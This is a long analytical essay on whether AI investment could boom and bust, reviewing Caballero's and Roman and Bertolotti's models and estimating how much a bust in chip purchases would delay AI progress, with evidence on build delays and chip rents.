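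The second possibility matters more for AI. If AI capital did 5% more work per unit, the low state in the example would no longer exist. Better algorithms alone improve real AI by far more than 5% a year. An economy whose boom failed to bring it to the high state might therefore still get there a little later, with correct prices. In that case optimism would affect only the timing of the transition.

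Caballero's model can't settle this because it holds the quality of AI fixed. Other parameter values would also widen the gap between the two limits. But the claim that a boom can have permanent effects depends on the low state lasting, and it may not last in a field that moves this fast.

Another problem is that the model applies a single depreciation rate of 5% to data centres, factories and all other capital, while Epoch AI uses a rate six times as high for compute. Chips bought in a boom would need replacing long before the economy reached K_M on Caballero's timescale.

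### What the investors don't consider

Investors in the model treat today's belief as permanent. This is partly reasonable, because a Bayesian doesn't expect an estimate to move in any particular direction. But they ignore the chance that the belief will fall below the required level and the price will drop suddenly. If they allowed for a crash, they would pay less at the start, and some booms would be too weak to succeed or might never begin. Caballero doesn't test how much this would change the results.

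They also all hold the same belief, so no sceptic sells shares short. Like *GATE*, the model leaves out competition neglect and debt. Adding debt would probably make failure more likely and more severe.

Capital in the model also moves freely between uses. Owners with too many data centres can turn them into factories at no cost, and whatever they build is available immediately. In reality, surplus AI chips would be useless for making cars. These simplifications help explain why the failed boom in the example is so mild.

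Interest rate data can help test the model, which predicts high rates during the boom, when firms compete for funds, and lower rates in the long run, when rich owners have plenty to lend. Caballero cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI releases. This fits the long-run prediction, but yields might also fall for other reasons, for instance because AI news makes investors more cautious and they buy safe bonds.

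### How the argument changed between drafts

In the January version, Caballero reached almost the opposite conclusion about investors. He argued that they could get from the low state to the high one with correct expectations, as long as they all stayed optimistic together. He wrote that high valuations were "not a symptom of irrational exuberance". A crash could also happen only because people came to expect one. In the first draft, from December 2025, he answered the question of whether AI is a bubble with "both yes and no".

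Caballero still held this view in May but had dropped it by 11 June, probably because he changed how owners in the model pay for the boom. In the January model, their consumption rose with their wealth, so when prices jumped they consumed more and invested more out of the same income. From June on, they have to give up consumption to invest, which makes a high starting price unaffordable.

The change also affects how price and capital move near the threshold. With the January parameters, they spiral away from K_M, much as capacity moved in waves in the delay equation. The paths to the two states then overlap, and shared beliefs can determine which path the economy takes. In the July equations, price and capital never spiral.

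In the January example, the high state also had 3.5 times as much capital as the low state, compared with 1.33 times in the July example. Quotations from the paper are clearer when they name the version. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the January abstract in *You gotta' believe!* (2026), and the post's title fits that version better than the later ones.

A smaller change came between June and July. The June drafts describe the beliefs as "Bayesian extrapolation" and cite research on investors who expect recent gains to continue. In July, Caballero calls them simply Bayesian and instead cites Pástor and Veronesi on learning about new technologies. The formula for x(t) did not change.

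Under the July reading, investors may have started with a sensible guess about an uncertain technology and been unlucky, whereas under the June reading they overreacted to good news. A failed boom would look the same in either case, so we couldn't use it to tell which kind of investor caused it.

### Why this isn't return-chasing

Even the June investors don't follow a return-chasing rule. Caballero writes that their belief falls when realised returns fail to confirm it, but in the equations, the signal they learn from doesn't depend on how much capital exists or what it costs. Their optimism fades at the same speed whether they build a lot or a little, so neither a glut nor a price boom affects it.

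Caballero's model therefore produces one boom and one correction, and a second boom would require a new increase in optimism from outside the model. A return-chasing rule, by contrast, can produce repeated cycles.

Investors who chased returns would probably give up sooner. In Caballero's successful boom, the interest rate rises while the realised return on capital stays low. Anyone who judged AI by its recent earnings would see capital earning less than a loan, and might stop buying well before the economy reached K_M. Only the initial jump in prices, which gives existing owners a large gain, could mislead them. If they took that gain as a sign of more to come, the boom would start stronger and they would be disappointed sooner.

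## A model in which AI investment cycles without any outside shock

Roman and Bertolotti, unlike Caballero, describe a market that can boom and bust indefinitely without an outside shock. They ask whether AI could enter another "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest like that of the 1980s.

Their basic model follows the supply x of a product, the demand y for it and the investment z in making it:

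dx/dt = b × z − d × x

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u) − α × x × y

dz/dt = α × x × y − c × z

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows at rate r, but this growth slows as demand nears u, the size of the market. The term αxy stands for sales, which use up demand and bring in new investment. Investment fades at rate c when sales stop.

Demand here means unmet demand. Roman and Bertolotti compare it to hunger, which disappears after a meal and then returns.

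The third equation is the crude return-chasing rule mentioned earlier, under which investors ignore costs. Solving it shows that investment at any moment is a weighted sum of past sales, in which a sale made t time units ago has weight e^(−ct). With c at 0.05, as in the paper, the average age of the sales in this sum is 20 time units. Investors therefore behave much like Nerlove's farmers with adaptive expectations, except that they follow sales instead of prices.

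A boom starts when demand has built up and supply is scarce. Sales rise and investment follows, but supply keeps growing after customers have bought most of what they wanted. Sales and investment then fall and supply wears out, while demand slowly recovers.

### Where cycles begin

Suppose someone puts one unit of supply into an untouched market, where demand equals u. The unit sells αu per time unit and lasts 1/d time units on average. Each unit of sales brings in a unit of investment, which lasts 1/c and creates b units of supply per time unit. One unit of supply therefore leads to

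N = αbu / (cd)

new units. If N is below 1, the industry dies out. Hernández-López and Wang (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective on the Influence of Allee Effects in Oncolytic Virotherapy*, use the same three equations for a virus that attacks a tumour. There, N is the number of new infections that one infected cell causes.

In a steady state, each unit of supply leads to exactly one new unit, so demand must have fallen to a share s = 1/N of the market's size. To see whether the steady state lasts, we can follow a small disturbance that changes as e^(λt). The three equations then require

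λ³ + (c + d + rs)λ² + rs(c + d)λ + rcd(1 − s) = 0

Hernández-López and Wang give the same coefficients in their own notation. By a standard test for cubic equations, the disturbance dies out if the second coefficient times the third is larger than the last. After dividing by r, this gives

(c + d + rs)(c + d)s > cd(1 − s)

The paper sets c and d to 0.05, r to 0.01, b to 0.025 and u to 100. The two sides are then equal at s ≈ 0.197, so cycles begin when N is about 5.1 and α is about 0.0051. Roman and Bertolotti's own formula gives the same α, which they round to 0.005.

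| Investment response α | New units from one unit of supply (N) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | below 1 | supply dies out and demand stays at 100 |
| 0.001 to 0.0051 | 1 to 5.1 | supply, demand and investment settle |
| above 0.0051 | above 5.1 | cycles continue indefinitely |

In this model, lasting busts can occur without bad news, a false belief or a separate build delay, as long as investors respond strongly to past sales and supply lasts for a while. But chasing sales doesn't always lead to lasting cycles, since the market settles under a fairly wide range of conditions.

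An earlier model suggests that such cycles don't depend on investors ignoring costs. *Business cycles, bifurcations and chaos in a neo-classical model with investment dynamics* (Hallegatte, Ghil and colleagues, 2008) presents a model in which cycles also arise without outside shocks, because of the way investment and profit affect each other.

In Roman and Bertolotti's model, α sets both how fast supply meets demand and how strongly investment responds to sales. If we use a separate parameter for each, only the one for investment appears in the stability condition, so Roman and Bertolotti are right to describe the threshold as a limit on investment.

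Stronger investment starts to reduce purchases well before cycles begin. In the steady state, customers buy r × u × s × (1 − s) per time unit, which is highest when s is one half and α is 0.002. Above that α, investment depletes demand so far that it regrows more slowly, as overfishing does to a fish stock. At the threshold for cycles, purchases are 37% below their peak.

Setting c and d equal also makes cycles more likely. For a given sum of the two rates, the right-hand side of the condition is largest when they are equal, so cycles require a higher N if investment fades much faster or much more slowly than supply wears out.

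### How long a cycle would take

At the threshold, a full cycle lasts 2π / √(rs(c + d)), or about 448 time units with the paper's parameters. Roman and Bertolotti don't say how long a time unit is, but supply lasts 20 time units on average. If supply meant AI chips that last three years on average, one cycle would take about 67 years.

Most of that time is spent waiting for demand to recover, and demand for AI would surely recover faster. If unmet demand could grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as quarterly additions of AI compute have been growing, and chips and investment both last three years on average, the cycle takes about 20 years. If investment lasts only six months, the cycle shortens to about 13 years, but N must exceed 9.5 for it to start, compared with 5.9 when investment lasts three years.

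Cycles further above the threshold would probably be even longer, because demand falls lower and takes more time to recover. All of these cycles are much longer than Davidson's median takeoff of about three years, so during a takeoff the size of the first overshoot would matter more than whether later cycles died out.

### Technologies that enlarge each other's markets

Roman and Bertolotti then connect several technologies in a network, each with its own supply, demand and investment. The size of a technology's market is no longer fixed. For technology i,

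du_i/dt = σ × max(0, sum over its neighbours k of (y_k − y_i))

where σ is the strength of spillovers between technologies. A market grows when its neighbours have more demand than it does, and it never shrinks.

Roman and Bertolotti first ran the model without supply or investment, so that each technology grew towards the limit of its market. Faster growth made the technologies stagnate earlier and at a lower level. This is probably because a technology gains from its neighbours only while it lags behind them, and the gaps close sooner when all of them grow quickly. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that private AI development, with its fast growth and limited sharing of knowledge, may saturate early. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only lagging technologies gain from their neighbours.

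The runs of the full model use ten technologies, each linked to about five others, and set α at 0.001. With σ at 0.001, the market overshoots once and then settles, but with σ at 0.005, it goes through irregular booms and busts that tend to grow.

At α = 0.001 and the starting size of 100, the formula gives an N of exactly 1, so without spillovers the industry would barely exist. Because N rises in proportion to market size, a single market with this α starts to cycle once its size passes about 508. Spillovers therefore make the industry viable and, if they are strong enough, unstable.

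After that, the instability can sustain itself. When technologies are at different points in their cycles, some always have less demand than their neighbours, and the markets for those technologies keep growing as a result. *Diffusion of technological innovation on networks leads to chaotic boom-bust cycles*, a short abstract of the work, describes the technologies rising and falling together at first, with the irregular pattern coming later.

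In the delay equation, by contrast, computing that created its own demand made the market steadier. Investors in that equation look at the return on each unit of capacity, whereas investors in this model look at total sales, which rise with the size of the market. The effect of growing demand on AI investment may therefore depend on which measure investors watch. The sales term also overstates the effect, because it lets each unit of supply sell five times as much when demand is five times as large, which is impossible for a chip that is already busy all day.

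Roman and Bertolotti also compared networks in which most technologies have a similar number of links with networks in which a few hubs have most of the links. With the same number of technologies and the same average number of links, the hub networks became unstable at lower values of α and σ. They attribute this to hubs synchronizing and amplifying local booms. They suggest that a few dominant platforms would have this effect in practice, and that open standards could counteract it by spreading the links more evenly.

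Their policy advice is less consistent on spillovers. They recommend slower investment and more diffusion of knowledge between technologies, but in the full model stronger spillovers (a higher σ) cause the busts. Open standards would help only if the benefit of a more even network outweighed the harm from stronger spillovers, and the paper doesn't test whether it does.

### Chaos and collapse

They describe the irregular cycles as chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in starting conditions grows exponentially. In two runs whose initial demand differed by 0.01, the gap grew at a rate of about 0.001 per time unit. Some of this growth may only reflect the swings getting larger.

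The model's chaos is too weak to answer Muth's objection that investors would learn to foresee a regular cycle and profit from it. A small error grows by less than 60% over 448 time units, the length of a cycle at the threshold, so someone who knew the equations and had good data could still predict the next bust.

Roman and Bertolotti also report that the chaotic phase eventually ends with demand collapsing to zero. The equations don't support a permanent collapse, because once supply has worn out, any remaining demand grows again at rate r. More likely, demand falls so low that it can't recover before the run ends. If demand dropped to a billionth of its former level, it would take more than 2,000 time units to grow back.

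### The comparison with NFTs

The only boom-and-bust data in the paper come from non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records that certify ownership of a digital item such as a picture. Nadini, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the NFT revolution*, collected 6.1 million NFT trades from June 2017 to April 2021. After an early burst of interest, daily trading stayed at about $60,000 until mid-2020, then grew 150-fold in eight months.

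Roman and Bertolotti plot the number of transactions from July 2018 to November 2020 next to a chaotic run of their model and find that the patterns look alike. They chose the parameters to illustrate the model's typical behaviour rather than fitting them to the data. Many other models could also produce an irregular series of spikes.

They also measure demand by the number of transactions. In the model, however, transactions correspond to αxy, which is satisfied demand, while y is unmet demand. The two can move in opposite directions at the height of a boom.

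The plotted series ends before the NFT market's largest boom and bust, so it doesn't cover the final collapse that the model is supposed to explain. Monthly trading fell by 97% between January and September 2022 (Carpenter, 2022, *The NFT market is in shambles. Here’s what could come next*), but the market didn't disappear. EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* reports over 600,000 transactions in one week of November 2026. Those sales come to about $5 million a day, some 80 times the level before the boom, although the two sources may not count the same trades.

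An outside shock may also explain much of the NFT boom. Nadini and colleagues cite earlier research in which cryptocurrency prices drove NFT prices. NFTs are also a poor guide to data centres, because anyone can create more NFTs quickly without building anything that lasts.

### From a consumable to AI

Nobody in the model has expectations, so investors can't misjudge future demand or overlook their competitors' orders. The model therefore can't help decide between the explanations of overbuilding in shipping and railways. Without prices or costs, it also has no break-even level, so it can show a bust in investment but not whether a glut came before it.

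The assumption that sales use up demand fits food better than computing. A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions this month will have new questions to answer next month, and it may want more AI if the service works well. The assumption is more reasonable for chips. Roman and Bertolotti mention products that come in generations, such as cars and game consoles, and a cloud company that has just filled its data centres may likewise wait for the next generation of chips.

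The model contains no measure of what AI can do, so it can't be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive or how long a bust would delay it. In the version without investment, y can represent a technology's performance, but not in the full model. There, y falls with every sale, whereas AI systems don't get worse when people buy them.

Market size u is the closest thing to technological progress in the full model, since Roman and Bertolotti describe it as a technology's potential for development. It never falls, and in the chaotic runs it keeps growing through the busts, whereas in the stable runs it levels off. If u represented progress in AI, busts would therefore go with more progress. But u in these equations depends only on differences in demand between technologies, and a fall in investment has no direct effect on it, so this result should not be taken as good news about AI.

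## How much a bust would delay advanced AI

Neither Caballero's model nor Roman and Bertolotti's gives a delay in years. We can estimate one by working out how much a bust would slow the growth of computing power, and then how much that would slow AI progress.

### Chips during a bust

Suppose the stock of AI compute doubles every seven months, the estimate given earlier for the world since 2022, and a quarter of it wears out each year, which is between the rates used so far. A seven-month doubling is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 × 12/7, or 119% a year. To grow that fast and replace what wears out, firms have to buy 119 + 25 = 144% of the stock a year. If they halve their purchases to 72%, the stock still grows at 72 − 25 = 47% a year. Halving investment therefore lowers the growth rate of compute by about 60%.

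If firms cut purchases by two thirds, a drop similar to the one in British railways, the stock would still grow at 23% a year. They would have to cut purchases by 83% for the stock to stop growing.

These growth rates apply at the moment of the cut. If purchases stay at the lower level, growth keeps slowing because the same number of new chips is added to a larger stock each year. After a halving, 100 units of compute become 142 in one year and 174 in two, compared with 1,077 after two years on the old trend. Over the two years, compute grows at about 23% of its trend rate. Better chips would help a little. If a dollar bought 40% more compute each year, a flat budget would keep growth at about a third of trend.

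### Why time horizons might follow compute

For the second step, Whitfill and colleagues derive a very simple rule, in which the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They begin with

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A × C is effective compute, and F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

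dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a lab's research compute, both grow at the same rate g. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Then

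growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Under these equations, ε must be constant for compute and time horizon to have grown steadily from 2019 to 2025. Halving compute growth would therefore halve time-horizon growth. This rule would not hold if ε changed as AI improved.

The paper's values of about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate, which is a reasonable match for such rough inputs.

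A constant ε also implies that, among models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's by running METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

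They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training performance, the R² rose to 0.949.

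Two model families are limited evidence, and the researchers don't call the result decisive. Some flattening also remained after the correction. A curve that allows for it fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and changes long forecasts a lot. The difference matters much less for a short bust, because the fit covers about a 10,000-fold range of compute and a two-year slump would put a lab behind by a far smaller factor.

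### The slowdown in OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts through 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that compute per dollar would keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

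On this path, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because AI reaches any task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. With the flattening curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

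This is a planned slowdown, not a bust. OpenAI expected to buy more compute every year, but with slower growth, and there was no earlier overinvestment that would have made progress come sooner. But the rule connecting compute to time horizon applies to any path of compute, including a boom followed by a slump.

### Adding up a boom and a bust

If progress is proportional to compute growth, we can measure everything in years of trend. Three years at 1.25 times the trend rate bring 3.75 years' worth of progress, a gain of 0.75. Two years at 0.2 times the trend rate, slightly worse than the slump after purchases halve, bring 0.4 years' worth, a loss of 1.6. In general,

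delay = years of trend lost in the bust − years of trend gained in the boom

which here is 1.6 − 0.75 = 0.85 years, provided that growth then returns to its old rate. With a seven-month doubling, 0.85 years corresponds to having 2.7 times less compute than on the trend.

The boom and the bust affect different milestones differently.

| Arrival on the old trend | Arrival with the boom and bust | Difference |
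|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 0.4 years early |
| 3.75 years | 3 years | 0.75 years early |
| 4 years | 4.25 years | 0.25 years late |
| 4.15 years | 5 years | 0.85 years late |
| 10 years | 10.85 years | 0.85 years late |

A milestone that would take 3.75 years on trend arrives nine months early, at the top of the boom. A milestone only five months further along the trend arrives ten months late, because AI takes the whole bust to make those five months of trend progress. Someone who knew exactly how bad a bust would be could therefore still be wrong about whether a milestone would arrive early or late.

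Growth might not return to its old rate after the bust. If it recovers to only 80% of trend, each later year's worth of trend progress takes 1.25 years, which adds three months to the delay. If it recovers to only 50%, each one adds a full year.

| Arrival on the old trend | Delay with full recovery | Delay with recovery to 80% | Delay with recovery to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.85 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
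| 10 years | 0.85 years | 2.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 years | 0.85 years | 4.8 years | 16.7 years |

The delay to distant milestones depends much more on the speed of the recovery than on the depth of the bust. The delays in the OpenAI projection are long because growth never returns to its old rate.

The simple sum also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life of months. But in their equation, the speed of adjustment is proportional to compute growth, so when compute grows at a fifth of its trend rate, adjustment takes about five times as long.

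If the half-life at trend growth is six months, then when the bust in the example ends, algorithms are only two months behind schedule, compute is ten months behind, and AI as a whole is about six months behind. The rest of the delay appears during the recovery, when algorithms improve slowly because labs ran too few experiments in the slump, and the total again comes to 0.85 years. People assessing the bust when it ends would therefore probably underestimate the delay.

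### When AI does part of the research

The rule counts compute as the only input to better algorithms. Including human researchers as an input changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then lower time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change the result much more, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that they now matter.

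Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At this doubling rate, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months. The OpenAI projection's date of 2033 and the old trend's date of 2029 now both look much too late.

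World compute hasn't sped up to match, since the amount chipmakers add each quarter doubles only about every nine months. Part of the change may come from the tests. In January, METR (2026) noted that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Labs had been shifting compute to this kind of training, which had previously used very little. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. If that is right, the compute rule could work again after a one-time jump. But time horizons were still growing about tenfold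 a year in November.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

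Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding about training compute does at least count against Benjamin Todd's simpler explanation, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic might have made one unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would bring future progress forward without raising its lasting pace.

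However, Whitfill and colleagues' rule covers all of a lab's research compute, including the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. This estimate still departs substantially from the compute rule, but less than METR's 80% does.

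Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a bust halved a lab's research compute, its software progress would fall by 27%. If AI also doubled the lab's research labour, software progress would be slightly faster than before the bust.

How easily labour can replace chips is uncertain. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double a lab's overall progress, which fits Greenblatt's formula. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates about ten times. In Cotra's calculation, progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithms, so labour must rise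 by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to roughly ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra's higher figure means AI has had a larger effect on researchers, but also that extra labour is a weaker substitute for compute. To keep progress at its new pace without faster growth in compute, AI would have to make researchers more productive every year. In a bust, it would have to raise their productivity even faster.

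The proportional rule can also hold when AI provides the research labour. Suppose AI did all the research, and the amount it did depended on how many chips ran it and how good the software was. With the weights Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, 1% more research labour eventually makes software about 0.64% better. If 1% better software in turn provides 1% more labour, software grows 2.6 times as fast as compute instead of 0.95 times. AI then progresses much faster, but still in proportion to compute growth, and the bust in the example still delays it by 0.85 years.

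The rule fails if 1% better software provides more than about 1.6% more labour. Software progress then accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, a runaway that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption. A bust could slow the start of such a runaway but couldn't prevent it. Nobody has measured well how much labour better software provides. METR's public findings don't settle it, although Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

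### What could shorten the delay

During a glut, a lab with money could rent chips cheaply and get more research compute for the same budget, even while the world's stock of chips was barely growing. The losses would fall mainly on the cloud companies and their lenders.

Epoch AI points out that the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total by taking a larger share. A lab could keep increasing its share in a bust if nobody outbid it. To stay on trend through the two years after purchases halve, a lab that started with 5% of world compute would need to end with 31%, and one that started with 10% would need 62%. One lab might manage that, but several could not all do so. This protection also shrinks as labs grow, since a lab that already uses a third of the world's chips has little left to take over.

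Algorithms don't wear out, so effective compute could keep growing during a bust. If all chip purchases stopped for a year and a quarter of existing chips failed, a doubling of software efficiency would still raise effective compute by 50%. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is that software efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, with a range from about 2-fold to 37-fold, though it would probably rise more slowly in a slump, when compute for experiments is short.

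Research that AI has already automated would also stay automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of the company's research teams, in which the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but the company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. A lab in a slump would keep the real gain as long as it could afford to run the models, although running them would use chips that experiments also need.

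If AI assistance speeds up later progress, the labs also catch up sooner. A shortfall that would set them back 0.85 years at the old pace would set them back only about five months if the pace had doubled by the time of the recovery.

### What could lengthen it

Research budgets are the easiest thing for a lab to cut, because it can cancel a training run within weeks, whereas its data centres are already built and need paying customers. Investors who wanted profits might therefore make labs move chips from research to serving users. If a lab permanently halved the share of its compute that went to research, its research compute would fall one doubling behind, adding another seven months of delay.

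*Finance and AI Timelines*, a response to AI 2027, argues that in a bear market investors would push labs towards products such as customer-service agents, because building a superhuman AI researcher makes no money until it succeeds. This argument is weaker now that labs sell coding agents and also use them for their own research, but it still applies to large experiments that won't lead to a product.

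Staff might leave too, but in Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers, this causes surprisingly little delay. If compute doubles every seven months, a lab that permanently lost half its researchers would end up about three months behind. This estimate treats researchers as interchangeable. Losing the few people who know how to run the largest training jobs would delay progress more, unless they joined a competitor that was still building.

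Chip suppliers could do more lasting harm by cancelling factories during the slump, because replacing them takes years and labs could be short of chips in the recovery. There is little evidence yet on how suppliers would behave. If the shortage held growth to 60% of trend for two years after the bust, it would add 0.8 years to the delay, nearly as much as the boom and bust themselves would cause.

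The table changes the example in one way at a time.

| Change to the boom and bust | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 years |
| Labs take over surplus chips, so their compute grows at half of trend in the bust | 0.25 years |
| The extra capacity from the boom stands idle and brings no progress forward | 1.6 years |
| Labs permanently halve the share of compute they use for research | 1.4 years |
| A chip shortage holds growth to 60% of trend for two years after the bust | 1.65 years |
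| The bust lasts four years instead of two | 2.45 years |

An investment overshoot speeds up AI only if somebody uses the extra chips for research. If the chips sit idle for lack of customers, the boom offsets none of the 1.6-year delay from the bust.

### Forecasters who disagree about the delay

People who expect a long delay generally see AI progress as a set of exponential trends that all depend on money. In a discussion of a possible crash in AI shares, a reader of Todd's newsletter argued that investment pays for growth in compute and staff, so a crash would end that growth and slow progress in algorithms as well. The reader thought AI would suffer much more than internet technology did after the dot-com crash, and compared AI with the iPhone, whose maker, Apple, had over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it.

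Todd agreed that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a great deal, but replied that past spending had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending today, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have revived investment. This persuaded the reader that falling investment and slower progress were less likely to reinforce each other. Todd also conceded that a share price crash was more likely to reduce compute spending than when he first wrote about it, because companies now borrow more to buy chips.

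The lag before a cut takes effect matters more if advanced AI is close. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation holds, the chips for it are already installed or on order, and a bust in 2028 would come too late to delay it. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings in much the same way, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still run into bottlenecks. For anyone who expects advanced AI in the late 2030s, how quickly compute grows after a bust matters more than the bust itself.

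Forecasters also disagree about who would fund research after a bust. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* argued that independent labs that depend on investors' money might disappear in a long bear market, but that frontier research would continue inside profitable technology companies or with government support. Google was at or near the frontier when the commenter wrote, which shows that a lab doesn't need outside investors to compete. The commenter also thought that the United States and China would each spend public money rather than fall behind the other.

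The investor Ruchir Sharma expects a similar shake-out among start-ups. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?"), he thinks most of some 70,000 AI start-ups would be at risk and a few survivors would carry the technology forward. But he also thinks productivity gains could take decades to appear. That would be a delay in the economy's adoption of AI, and it could be long even if a bust set the labs back by only a few months.

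## Whether the conditions for a bust hold in the AI build-out

In the delay equation, a spending boom leads to a bust only if capacity takes a long time to build, investors respond strongly to a shortage without allowing for what is already on order, and new computing capacity creates too little demand to fill it. AI capacity clearly takes a long time to build, but the evidence on investors' expectations and future demand is much weaker.

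### How long capacity takes to build

The build delay depends on how much compute a company wants. Epoch AI estimated the following delays in 2025 for an AI lab.

| What the lab has to wait for | Size of the investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
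| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay, although Epoch AI says it might add only four months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about three years, so the delay would grow by a year every three years. In the delay equation, a delay that lengthens during a boom can set off growing cycles.

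The 2026 evidence fits the middle of the table. In August, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said land, power and buildings were "often two to three years out", SiliconANGLE reported. That month, Nvidia agreed to support the financing of a large campus for OpenAI in Ohio. Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.

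Installing the chips takes much less time. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies got Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

A company can therefore start a site now and decide later how many chips to put in it. The later decision may well involve more money. In Ohio, each generation of hardware could bring Nvidia $150–200 billion (Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*), while Nvidia's guarantee for the land, power and buildings is capped at $105 billion. If demand were lower than expected, companies could leave some of the buildings empty, and the glut of chips would be smaller than one would expect from the number of sites.

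### What chip rents show

In a glut, the rent for AI chips should fall, and older chips should lose customers first. The opposite has happened since late 2025. On a one-year contract, the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Every type of chip was sold out for immediate hire.

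Chip rents kept rising later in the year. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17–21% from 1 October. *直击英伟达财报电话会* ("Inside Nvidia's earnings call"; 王 and 谭, 2026) reports that some customers renewed long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. That figure comes from Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who has an interest in making old chips look valuable, but the independent price series also show rents rising.

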